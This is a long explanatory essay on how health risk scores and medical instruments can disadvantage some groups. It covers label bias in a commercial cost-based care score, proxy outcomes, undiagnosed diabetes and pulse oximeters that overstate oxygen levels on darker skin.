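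On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Participants thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage. In a separate study of 230 people, participants rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 and the specialist's at 25. They still recognised the discrimination, rating it 80 for the algorithm and 89 for the specialist.

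The difference in outrage was not statistically significant among the first 240 people in the main experiment. The researchers then announced that they would recruit more people, and the difference was significant in the larger sample, even after a correction for testing twice. They also ran five similar experiments with a different outrage scale. The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers.

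| Type of discrimination | Participants | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (main experiment) | 770 | 0.42 |
| Race | 122 | 0.80 |
| Race | 240 | 0.39 |
| Age | 241 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 241 | 0.46 |
| Gender, roughly representative UK sample | 1,503 | 0.26 |

The smallest experiment found the largest effect and the largest experiment found the smallest, so the British figure is probably the safest guide. An effect of 0.26 is modest. In about 57% of random pairings, the person who read about the specialist would be angrier than the person who read about the algorithm. People were also less likely to find a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated. But they were angrier about a discriminatory algorithm if its programmers were men at a company known for sexism, which suggests outrage partly depends on seeing the people behind the software.

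Other research also suggests that people judge algorithms leniently. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who received an unfavourable decision themselves thought it fairer, and reacted less negatively, if it came from AI. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study of public-sector hiring in which people viewed AI more favourably if they had first thought about the limits of human decisions.

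Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether meaningless mathematics impresses people. He recruited 200 people online who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. Each rated the summaries of two real papers. Eriksson had added a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper to one of the summaries, chosen at random. The equation raised ratings of the research by an average of 4.7 points out of 100. The effect was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, but he found no effect among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology.

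Among the 16 people with medical degrees, the effect was 3.0 points and not statistically significant. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to +11 points, so the experiment does not show that doctors are unaffected. Eriksson also measured how highly people rated the quality of the research, not whether they would think a risk score impartial.

Evidence from health care is more mixed. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI's classifications of patients over their own evidence, including when the treatment had no effect. Relying on a wrong classification is worrying, but it is different from accepting a discriminatory one. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* found that the public strongly prefers human professionals to make medical decisions, even though it thinks they are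 more likely than AI to be culturally biased.

Official approval and explanations may help reassure people. Wadley, in *The algorithm will see you now?*, describes research in which American adults were more likely to trust medical AI that had regulatory approval, certification or representative data. A model trained on representative data can still predict the wrong outcome. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries. In it, 75% were comfortable with medical calculators that use race, rising to 88% if their provider explained why. This kind of survey cannot show whether a poor explanation would have reassured them just as well.

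A study by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) seems to contradict Bigman's. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, people held a hospital more responsible for a harmful event, and were more likely to take legal action, if AI was involved than if only a human doctor was. The reaction was weaker when people learned that doctors worked interactively with the AI. Both findings could be right, because a harmful error is bad whatever caused it, while people often judge discrimination by its motive and doubt that software has one. A biased care score may also do harm that nobody notices, because a patient who never gets a nurse's call may not know she missed one.

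These medical studies measured trust, comfort and blame. They did not compare reactions to a discriminatory doctor with reactions to an equally discriminatory score, so applying Bigman's result to hospitals is still an extrapolation.

### The case for writing the rule down

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can make discrimination much easier to prove, so bias in risk scores doesn't mean that care should be rationed by human judgement instead. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the paper's four authors, also worked on the study of the commercial care score, so he knows that software can do harm.

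Their argument starts with how hard it is to find out why a person made a decision. People may lie about their reasons, and psychological research suggests that they often don't know them. Suppose a nurse choosing patients for a care programme picks few Black patients. If an investigator asks why, the nurse may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with the choice.

If software chose the patients, the investigator can change one fact about a patient and see whether the decision changes. She can also check what outcome the developers set it to predict and what data they gave it. She can then work out how much of the gap comes from the chosen outcome, the inputs, poor prediction or real differences between the groups. If nurses can overrule the software, she can see when they did.

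Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues agree with the common objection that nobody can understand a complex model by reading its code, but reply that an investigator can experiment with the model, which is impossible with a nurse's mind. They add that algorithms quantify trade-offs that people would otherwise leave vague, and that better predictions can help disadvantaged groups. They cite research on New York courts that found an algorithm could in principle let judges jail 42% fewer defendants before trial with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have gained the most.

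The commercial care score supports their case. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the racial gap to the choice of cost because they had the score, its training data and patients' health records. If doctors' judgement had produced the same gap, a fixable cause would have been far harder to find. Even in Porter's history, the railways could question the Corps's assumptions partly because the Corps had to produce a calculation.

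But Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues add the condition that developers must keep every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without these safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Benjamin points out that most analysts have no access to widely used commercial algorithms. Developers also need to record the options they rejected. In the car-finance project, keeping only the final model would have preserved the cut-off of 500 but not the earlier plan to match people with dealers.

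### The argument over who gets a kidney

The redesign of America's kidney allocation system shows what can happen when the public sees a formula before it takes effect. Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials worked on the redesign between 2004 and 2014. The old system wasted some of the benefit of donated kidneys, for example by giving a young donor's kidney to an older person who was not expected to live long.

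Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), which reports a talk by Robinson, explains how the proposals changed. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit body that runs the system, at first focused on the total years of life that transplants would add. A 2008 proposal based on this aim would have favoured younger patients across the board. One patient with polycystic kidney disease objected that it would penalise people who had looked after their kidneys and so needed a transplant later in life. This objection was about what people deserve, and the patient could make it without statistical training.

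A later proposal would have allocated a fifth of the kidneys mainly by patients' expected longevity and matched the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The government argued that using age so explicitly would break age discrimination law. The system introduced in late 2014 relied less on matching by age and more on waiting time. Surgeons using their own judgement could have favoured younger patients for years without anyone having a rule to object to.

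The debate about age and fairness in the formula also drew attention away from the boundaries of the territories within which UNOS offered organs. These boundaries were explicit, but few people paid attention to them, although waiting times differed by a factor of up to twenty between territories. Wealthier patients could join waiting lists in several places. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from just across the state line in New Jersey would have gone to someone there, even if that person was less ill. UNOS later replaced the fixed territories with circles around each donor hospital.

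Robinson also found that an outsider could not understand the system from documents alone, and that a few minutes of talking with an insider could change his own view. The kidney system may also be unusually well suited to public debate, because a federal law created it and a public mandate required its reform, while a company that sells risk scores to insurers does not have to hold hearings.

### When a formula hides a choice and when it exposes one

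The kidney rules and the commercial care score were both precise, so precision does not determine whether a formula hides a choice. That depends on whether outsiders can see what the formula is meant to achieve and what else its makers considered, whether they can test it, and whether anyone has to answer their objections. A formula hides a choice when people see only its result. This happened to a liver patient who was told she would not understand her score, and to people who have gone to court over scores that nobody explained.

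If the insurer in the two-town example tells a patient in the second town that she is "not high-risk", she has little to dispute and may assume that others are more ill. She could respond more easily if it told her that it offers nurses only to people whose care it expects to cost at least $8,000, because she could then point out that her care is cheap because the nearest doctor is two hours away.

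## Checking what the score predicts

Once an insurer admits that it selects patients by expected cost, anyone can ask whether the programme should select by cost. To answer, an investigator needs the exact definition of the label and a more direct measure of what the programme is meant to achieve, but doesn't need the model's code.

### A perfect prediction of cost

A hypothetical health plan wants to offer a nurse to its sickest members. In group A, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year. In group B, each leads to only $1,500, because members live farther from clinics and skip some care. The plan ranks members by a score that perfectly predicts next year's spending.

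A predicted cost of $6,000 then means three conditions for someone in group A and four for someone in group B. If the threshold is $6,000, someone in group A qualifies with three conditions, but someone in group B with three has a predicted cost of $4,500 and would have to develop a fourth to qualify.

The same reasoning works for any score that is calibrated for cost. Let H be a patient's number of conditions, C the spending, R the predicted spending and k_g the average spending per condition in group g. If spending is proportional to illness within each group, then at any score

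E[C | R, g] = k_g × E[H | R, g]

Calibration for cost means that E[C | R, g] = R. Putting R on the left and dividing by k_g gives

E[H | R, g] = R / k_g

At the same score, members of group B have a third more conditions than members of group A (2,000/1,500 = 4/3). This ratio doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. If a developer added inputs or replaced a regression with boosted trees, group B would still have a third more conditions at every score, as long as the predictions stayed calibrated for cost. Calibrating the score for illness instead would make it miscalibrated for cost, because the same spending corresponds to a different amount of illness in each group.

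This is label bias, a gap between the label and what it stands for that differs between groups. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), which studies algorithms that score applications, writes a biased label as the true value plus an error. The extra bias from the label depends on

E[error | group A] − E[error | group B]

so an error with the same average in both groups cancels out. In the health plan, suppose the analyst converts spending into conditions at $2,000 each. The error is zero in group A. In group B it is minus one for a member with four conditions and minus two for a member with eight, so the sickest people lose the most. The same analysis shows that an algorithm trained on an unbiased label can still be biased, so a score that passes this check still has to pass others.

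*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats biased measurement as inevitable, and as especially serious for discrimination when it skews labels against a vulnerable group.

### The model that developers cannot test

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general account of proxy labels. It uses Y* for what the decision-maker cares about, which nobody can observe directly, and Y for the recorded outcome that stands in for it. Building a score involves a measurement model, which is a set of assumptions about how Y* relates to the records, and a prediction model, which estimates Y from the inputs.

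Developers can test a prediction model on patients they held back from training, but they can't test a measurement model this way because the data contain no Y* to compare it with. In the imaginary health plan, the prediction model is perfect, but the measurement model, "illness equals spending divided by $2,000", is wrong for group B. Few developers write such an assumption down, but Guerdan and colleagues point out that anyone who trains a model on a recorded outcome has adopted one.

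They set out the relationships in a causal diagram, with arrows running from causes to effects. Past decisions can affect both Y and Y*, sometimes in opposite directions. A treatment programme may raise a patient's costs while improving her health, so with a cost label her recovery would look like a decline. The diagram leads to five sources of bias, shown here with invented examples from a care programme:

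| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Spending understates illness in group B |
| Intervention effects | Nurses kept some past patients out of hospital, so similar patients now look low-risk |
| Selective labels | The records show how each patient did with a nurse or without one, never both |
| Selection bias | Staff used to choose mostly group A patients, so there is little data on how nurses affect group B |
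| Confounding | Staff chose patients who seemed frail, but nobody recorded frailty |

Measurement error can affect any score, but the other four arise only when the decision can change the outcome, as a care programme is supposed to do.

Guerdan and colleagues also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from research on child-welfare screening. An evaluator imagines an oracle that predicts the label perfectly, then asks what would still be wrong. Any remaining problem is usually with the label. The $6,000 example applies this test using numbers.

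### Cost and illness at one hospital

Obermeyer and colleagues compared a real commercial score with both cost and illness. They studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, including 6,079 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The software behind the score used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year.

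The hospital automatically identified patients for its care-management programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Yet Black and White patients with the same score later had nearly the same costs. Average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. The score was therefore calibrated across race for cost, the outcome it predicted.

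Both results can be true because Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of conditions. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers held the specific conditions constant, so Black patients having conditions that are cheaper to treat could explain only part of it. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

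The researchers cannot say exactly why. Poorer patients are more likely to lack transport to a clinic, time off work or child care, which insurance does not provide. The researchers also cite evidence that many Black patients have less trust in the health system and that doctors perceive Black patients differently. In one experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to doctors, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

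Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 conditions against 1.2. Their care also cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540, and their average score was slightly higher. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the automatically identified group. Comparing these averages without accounting for the difference in health would have been misleading, and an investigator who looked only at who was selected might have concluded that the score favoured Black patients.

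Applied to these averages, the R / k_g formula gets the direction of the health gap right but overestimates its size. Dividing cost by conditions gives roughly $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. From these figures, the formula predicts that Black patients have about 41% more conditions than White patients with the same score, but the actual gap at the 97th percentile was 26%. One likely reason is that people with no chronic conditions still have medical bills, so spending is not strictly proportional to illness. An investigator should therefore measure the size of the gap directly.

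### What a different label changes

The researchers simulated how the gap affected places in the programme. They replaced a White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, again without race, changing only the label. One model predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each model, the table shows how much of each outcome the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, in data that the researchers had held back from training.

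| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well at finding patients with each outcome. The model trained on conditions captured almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total costs, but its highest-scoring group had nearly twice the share of Black patients. A developer who compared only predictive performance could easily have chosen the model trained on total costs without noticing this difference.

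### Why 46.5% and 26.7% are both right

The two figures measure different things, but they are easy to confuse because both seem to describe the Black share of the programme with the bias removed.

The 26.7% figure describes the patients a model would select if it were trained to predict chronic conditions from the previous year's data. The fair comparison is with the 14.1% from the model that predicts total costs, because the researchers built both models in the same way on the same data. The commercial score's 17.7% came from a model trained on different, national data.

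The 46.5% figure measures how unequal the patients near the threshold were. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have in the year being predicted, which no model could know in advance. It also replaced only White patients, and only with Black patients. Suppose a programme has three places and gives them to White patients with five, two and one conditions. It passes over two Black patients, with four and three conditions, and a White patient with four. The simulation would replace the White patients who have one and two conditions with the two Black patients, so Black patients would get two of the three places. Choosing the three sickest people would give Black patients only one place, because the White patient with four conditions would also get in.

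The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is the relevant result for a hospital that wants to know what would happen if it changed the label. The 46.5% figure is neither a forecast of what a better label would achieve nor the share that a ranking by illness would produce.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Among patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the study found no statistically significant difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions from among those with similar scores would have produced 26.9%. Doctors also had to consider practical matters the simulations left out, such as whether a patient lived in a nursing home. Still, the results do little to support the idea that a doctor's review will make up for a bad label.

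### The maker's reply

The study did not name the product, but New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. In October 2019 the regulators asked the company to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it.

By then the company had already confirmed the finding. Obermeyer and colleagues had contacted it after completing their analysis, and it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients from across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients at the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined health with cost, without changing the inputs or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.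 This was a trial on the company's data, so it does not show that any patient received different care.

Optum publicly defended the original model, telling Government Technology that it was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were supposed to use the cost model alongside other information, especially the doctor's expertise. In Undark's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, a spokesperson blamed one health system for using the tool incorrectly.

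Optum was right that the model predicted cost equally well for both races, and Obermeyer agreed. But he told Undark that "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk", and the wider evidence supports him. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation that judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said that cost is an efficient summary of health needs, available in many datasets and ready to use without cleaning, which helps explain why the whole industry made the same mistake.

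The dispute also shows why someone has to be responsible for comparing the label with the decision. The developer could honestly say that it sold a cost prediction, and the hospital could honestly say that it bought a tool for finding high-risk patients, even if nobody had checked whether the patients with high costs were the same ones with high need.

Even a hospital that runs a care-management programme only to save money has a reason to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs. The researchers accept that saving money is a reasonable argument for using cost as the label. But treating the most expensive patients does not guarantee the largest savings, since a patient on dialysis may be expensive with or without a nurse's help. According to the researchers, these programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency care, and they increase spending on primary care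 and help at home.

### Is the number of illnesses a fair yardstick?

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It counts only diagnosed conditions, so a person who can't get an appointment may look healthy as well as inexpensive to treat. If doctors missed more illness among Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions for Black patients against 3.8 for White patients. But the count could also overstate the gap, because patients who go to hospital more often have more chances to receive a diagnosis, and Black patients in the sample averaged 0.13 hospital stays a year against 0.09 for White patients.

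The researchers' best reply is a set of physical measurements, whose results do not depend on whether a doctor chooses to record a diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse blood sugar control, worse kidney function, higher cholesterol and more severe anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that these two gaps imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively. The measurements still depend on access to care, because a patient has to visit a clinic to get them.

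Counting conditions also gives a mild illness the same weight as a serious one, which probably made the racial gap look smaller in this sample. White patients were more likely to have an underactive thyroid (9% against 5%), while Black patients were more likely to have kidney failure (7% against 3%) or diabetes with complications (7% against 2%).

Guerdan and colleagues recommend checking a model against several outcomes when no single one is clearly right, and they cite Obermeyer's study as an example. The conditions and the measurements have different weaknesses, but both show that Black patients are sicker than White patients with the same score. Missing diagnoses alone would not explain this pattern.

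Even a good measure of how ill people are would not show how much a nurse could help them. A nurse would cut the risk of admission from 30% to 15% for the earlier patient who mixed up the pills. Ranking people by their number of conditions could still place that patient below someone with more illnesses, which a nurse could do little about.

Predicting hospital admissions does not solve this, because past care affects the records. Suppose most earlier patients who mixed up their pills had a nurse. Their recorded admission rate would be close to 15%, and a model trained on it would rank similar patients as fairly safe. The programme might then give the nurse to somebody else, leaving these patients with a 30% risk. Guerdan and colleagues cite research showing that models trained on recorded outcomes underestimate risk for the high-risk people who would respond best to help.

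A programme could measure benefit directly by offering some places at random and comparing patients who were offered one with those who were not. Obermeyer's study shows convincingly that the cost label put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients, but without such an experiment it could not show how much the Black patients would have gained from the programme. Ranking by cost is still hard to defend on grounds of benefit, because nobody offered evidence that patients with higher bills gain more from a nurse's help than equally sick patients with lower bills.

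### Repeating the analysis in 2025 and 2026

In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared the same three labels using a different measure, AEquity, which estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group. If two groups with the same label need very different amounts of data, the label may apply to different kinds of patients in each group.

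They applied it to claims data from 1,024 patients, balanced by race. Among people labelled high-risk by total cost, the Black and White values differed by 0.47. The scale is logarithmic, so one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. The difference was also significant when avoidable costs were the label. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

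Gulamali and colleagues call the problem "performance-invariant bias", meaning that a model performs equally well for two groups even though the people it selects from each are not alike. A developer could use their method to spot a possible problem with a label from only a small sample. However, the method measures how similar the selected groups are, so an investigator would still need health data to find out which group was sicker.

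In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) reexamined the commercial score using 48,784 synthetic patient-years released by Obermeyer's team, which imitate the original records without exposing real patients. They converted the cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. On average the predictions looked accurate, at 1.35 conditions compared with the 1.36 that patients had.

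That average hid large errors. The score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for White patients. Part of this gap arose because the score underestimated illness among the sickest third of patient-years for both races, by an average of 0.78 conditions. That third included 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones. Even within it, the score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for White patients. Correcting only the general underestimate for very sick people would therefore leave much of the racial gap in place.

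Modenesi and colleagues also trained two new models that differed only in their label, which was cost in one and chronic conditions in the other. The racial gap was 0.13 conditions in the model trained on chronic conditions and 0.47 larger in the model trained on cost. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check on race alone would have missed. The R / k_g formula predicts this error if women generate more spending at the same level of illness. A programme that used the cost model to select patients could pass over sicker men. The gap between women and men was small in the commercial score, and the researchers detected none in the model trained on conditions.

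These results support the original explanation, but synthetic copies of one hospital's records can't show that the pattern exists elsewhere. The maker's check on 3.7 million patients is much better evidence that it does. Modenesi and colleagues also warn that comparing predictions with a recorded outcome cannot reveal bias in that outcome. If the diagnoses are incomplete, a model trained on them can pass this test and still miss illness.

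### Cost labels since 2019

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, hoped it would push the whole industry to change, according to PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Optum was then working with the researchers on a correction that they hoped to include in a later version of the product.

Progress since then seems to have been limited. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) wrote that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He did not say which products, if any, had changed. He also wrote that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs", and argued that they should not be allowed to. He added that the same problem affects poorer, rural and less-educated patients,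 and anyone else who gets less care than they need.

He proposes that buyers should ask whether the algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict, and whether it does so accurately for every group. The developer would have to name the outcome honestly but would not have to reveal trade secrets, because a buyer can compare the predictions with what happened to patients.

Researchers also continue to build new models to predict cost where cost is the intended target. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Franklin, to predict a year of medical costs. They want to improve on the score that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, uses to adjust payments for more than 65 million Americans. Cost is a much more natural label when the aim is to pay insurers more for members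 who will cost more than when the aim is to find people who need a nurse.

Yet if a group has always received too little care, even an accurate prediction of its costs will be low, and so will the payments meant to cover its future care. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) used data on 4.4 million people to test two ways of raising payments for minoritised racial and ethnic groups to a target chosen to be fairer. Both reached the target without worsening the payment system's overall fit to spending. The extra money would help patients only if insurers spent it on their care.

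## Checking how the records were made

Suppose a health plan switches from predicting cost to predicting diabetes. Diabetes is a better label for a programme meant to help people who have it, but the plan's records contain only the cases that a doctor has found. An investigator therefore also has to find out how each diagnosis and measurement got into the records, and who is missing from them.

### Illness that no doctor has found

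Take people in group g who share the same characteristics x, such as age and weight. If doctors never diagnose diabetes in someone who doesn't have it, then

P(diagnosed | x, g) = P(diabetes | x, g) × P(diagnosed | diabetes, x, g)

A model trained on diagnoses estimates a person's chance of being diagnosed, while the programme needs their chance of having the disease. For example, two people might each have a 2% risk of diabetes, but doctors find 80% of cases in the first person's group and 70% in the second's. A perfect prediction of diagnosis would then be 1.6% for the first person and 1.4% for the second. With a screening threshold of 1.5%, only the first gets a blood test. If the second person has diabetes, it stays out of the records, and a later model trained on those records will repeat the mistake.

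If doctors missed the same share of cases in both groups, the order of the scores would not change, so a programme with a fixed number of places would still select the same people.

Detecting the problem requires a test that people receive whether or not they see a doctor. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found one in the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, in which the US government interviews people and tests their blood. Using data on about 18,000 adults from 2011 to 2018, they trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever diagnosed a person with diabetes, based on age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They then compared its predictions with a fuller label, which counted anyone who had either a diagnosis or a blood test showing diabetes. Blood tests alone could miss people whose diabetes is well controlled.

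The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. At the same score, they were more likely than White people to have the disease. The developers of such a model could still show that it was well calibrated for diagnoses in every group, and more records of the same kind would not reveal the error.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that unequal access to doctors is part of the cause, citing evidence that Black patients visit primary care less often than White patients in similar health. Their comparison does not test that explanation, but the model is wrong whatever the cause. An insurer without survey data could look for the same sign by testing a random sample of members with no diabetes diagnosis. If undiagnosed diabetes is more common in one group than in another with the same scores, the label misses more of that group's illness.

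### Instruments that misread some patients

A test given to everyone helps only if it works equally well on everyone. The pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates how much oxygen a person's blood is carrying, does not. It shines two wavelengths of light through a finger and calculates the oxygen level from how much of each the blood absorbs. The more reliable method is to take blood from an artery and measure the oxygen directly. An oximeter is biased between groups if

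E[reading − true level | true level, group]

differs from one group to another.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many hospitals gave certain drugs only to patients whose oxygen level had fallen below about 94%. In *Common Medical Tool May Delay Treatment of Nonwhite Patients with COVID-19* (2022), Tianshi David Wu, who studied the effects, told Johns Hopkins Medicine that oximeters had become "de facto gatekeepers" for treatment. A small error can therefore determine whether a patient qualifies. If two patients both have a true level of 93%, but the oximeter shows 93% for one and 95% for the other, only the first qualifies.

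Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry*, studied 7,126 Covid-19 patients at five hospitals. Of these, 1,216 had arterial blood tests within ten minutes of an oximeter reading. Hidden low oxygen, meaning a true level below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, occurred in 17% of White patients, 29% of Black patients, and 30% of both Hispanic and Asian patients. On average, the oximeters overstated Black patients' oxygen by 1.2 percentage points more than White patients'.

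The researchers then used these results to estimate the true oxygen levels of other patients. For 1,903 people, the estimate fell to 94% or below before the oximeter showed it or staff started oxygen treatment. Staff never recognised that 451 of these patients, 247 of them Black, were eligible for the drugs. Among the rest, staff took a median of 1.0 hour longer to recognise eligibility in Black patients than in White patients. An hour may not matter much to most patients, so those who were never recognised as eligible are the greater concern.

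Because that analysis relied on estimated oxygen levels, the researchers followed it with one that used only measured levels. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examined 24,504 patients with paired measurements from 186 hospitals. The oximeters overstated oxygen by 0.93 percentage points more for Black patients than for White patients, and by 0.49 points more for Hispanic patients than for White patients. Among patients who arrived with normal readings, the odds that the oximeter would miss a need for treatment were 46% higher for Black patients and 18% higher for Hispanic patients than for White patients.

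This time the researchers could also see when patients received the drugs. The table covers patients whose first blood test showed a true level below 94%.

| Group | Median time to treatment if the oximeter missed the need | Median time if it showed the need |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 9.5 hours | 7.4 hours |
| Hispanic | 6.4 hours | 5.0 hours |
| White | 7.1 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Other | 6.8 hours | 6.1 hours |
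| All patients | 7.3 hours | 6.5 hours |

The delay looks longest for Black patients, but the differences between groups in the effect of a missed need were not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that false readings delay treatment for patients in general, and that Black and Hispanic patients get them more often. More than 43% of the patients whose need the oximeter missed were White, so correcting the instrument would help White patients too.

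The evidence on serious harm is less clear. Patients with a missed need had much higher odds of returning to hospital within 30 days, but the researchers could not tell whether the delay was why, and they found no significant difference in deaths. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarises a study of 26,603 intensive-care patients in which hidden low oxygen was associated with higher mortality.

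Both of Fawzy's studies used recorded race as a stand-in for skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues measured skin tone directly, with a handheld instrument, in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026). They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service had supplied for home use during the pandemic, collecting 11,018 paired readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. Readings were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, depending on the device.

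That small shift caused many more misses. The health service had told people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on darker skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin, which suggests that the readings were consistently too high, because a device that was only less precise on darker skin would tend to make more errors of both kinds. Unequal base rates are unlikely to explain this, because the analysis adjusted for true oxygen levels. However, everyone in the study was critically ill and on a ventilator, so the miss rates might differ for people at home.

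A risk score that uses oximeter readings will underestimate how ill some patients are. If its label also depends on oximeter readings, the developer may never notice, because the same error affects both the prediction and the outcome used to check it. Sleep medicine has a similar problem. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (Healthcare in Europe, 2026) reports that, when researchers used airflow to define breathing events, scoring based on oxygen readings found roughly 20% fewer of them in Black than in White participants. Clinics use such scoring to grade the severity of sleep apnoea, so a developer could train a model on those grades without realising that they depend on an oximeter.

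The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review's *Few manufacturers test pulse oximeters* describes an analysis of the summaries the agency publishes when it clears a device. Only 25% of the summaries published since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have run tests that their summaries left out, but a hospital could not have known this from the summaries.

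In January 2025 the FDA proposed stronger recommendations in a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It wants larger studies that assess skin tone with both a colour scale and an instrument, and a prominent label on devices that prove comparably accurate across skin tones. The recommendations would not be binding even when final. In October 2026 the agency listed finishing them as a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For now, a hospital can't assume that a cleared oximeter works equally well on all its patients.

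### Outcomes recorded only for some patients

Researchers could measure these errors only in patients who had an arterial blood test. In the 2022 study, 1,216 of the 7,126 patients (17%) had a blood test paired with an oximeter reading. The 2023 study included only patients who had at least one arterial test, so it could not show how often the oximeter was wrong for anyone else.

The patients who had the test were probably not a random sample. Doctors tend to order it when they are worried about someone, and a reassuring oximeter reading makes them worry less. The patients whose readings misled their doctors most may therefore be missing from these comparisons. All 8,635 patients in the 2023 study's analysis of missed treatment had arrived with normal readings and without extra oxygen, yet 46% died in hospital or left for a hospice. That suggests doctors mostly tested people who were getting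 worse. Fawzy and colleagues expect that this selection made the disparities in outcomes look smaller than they were.

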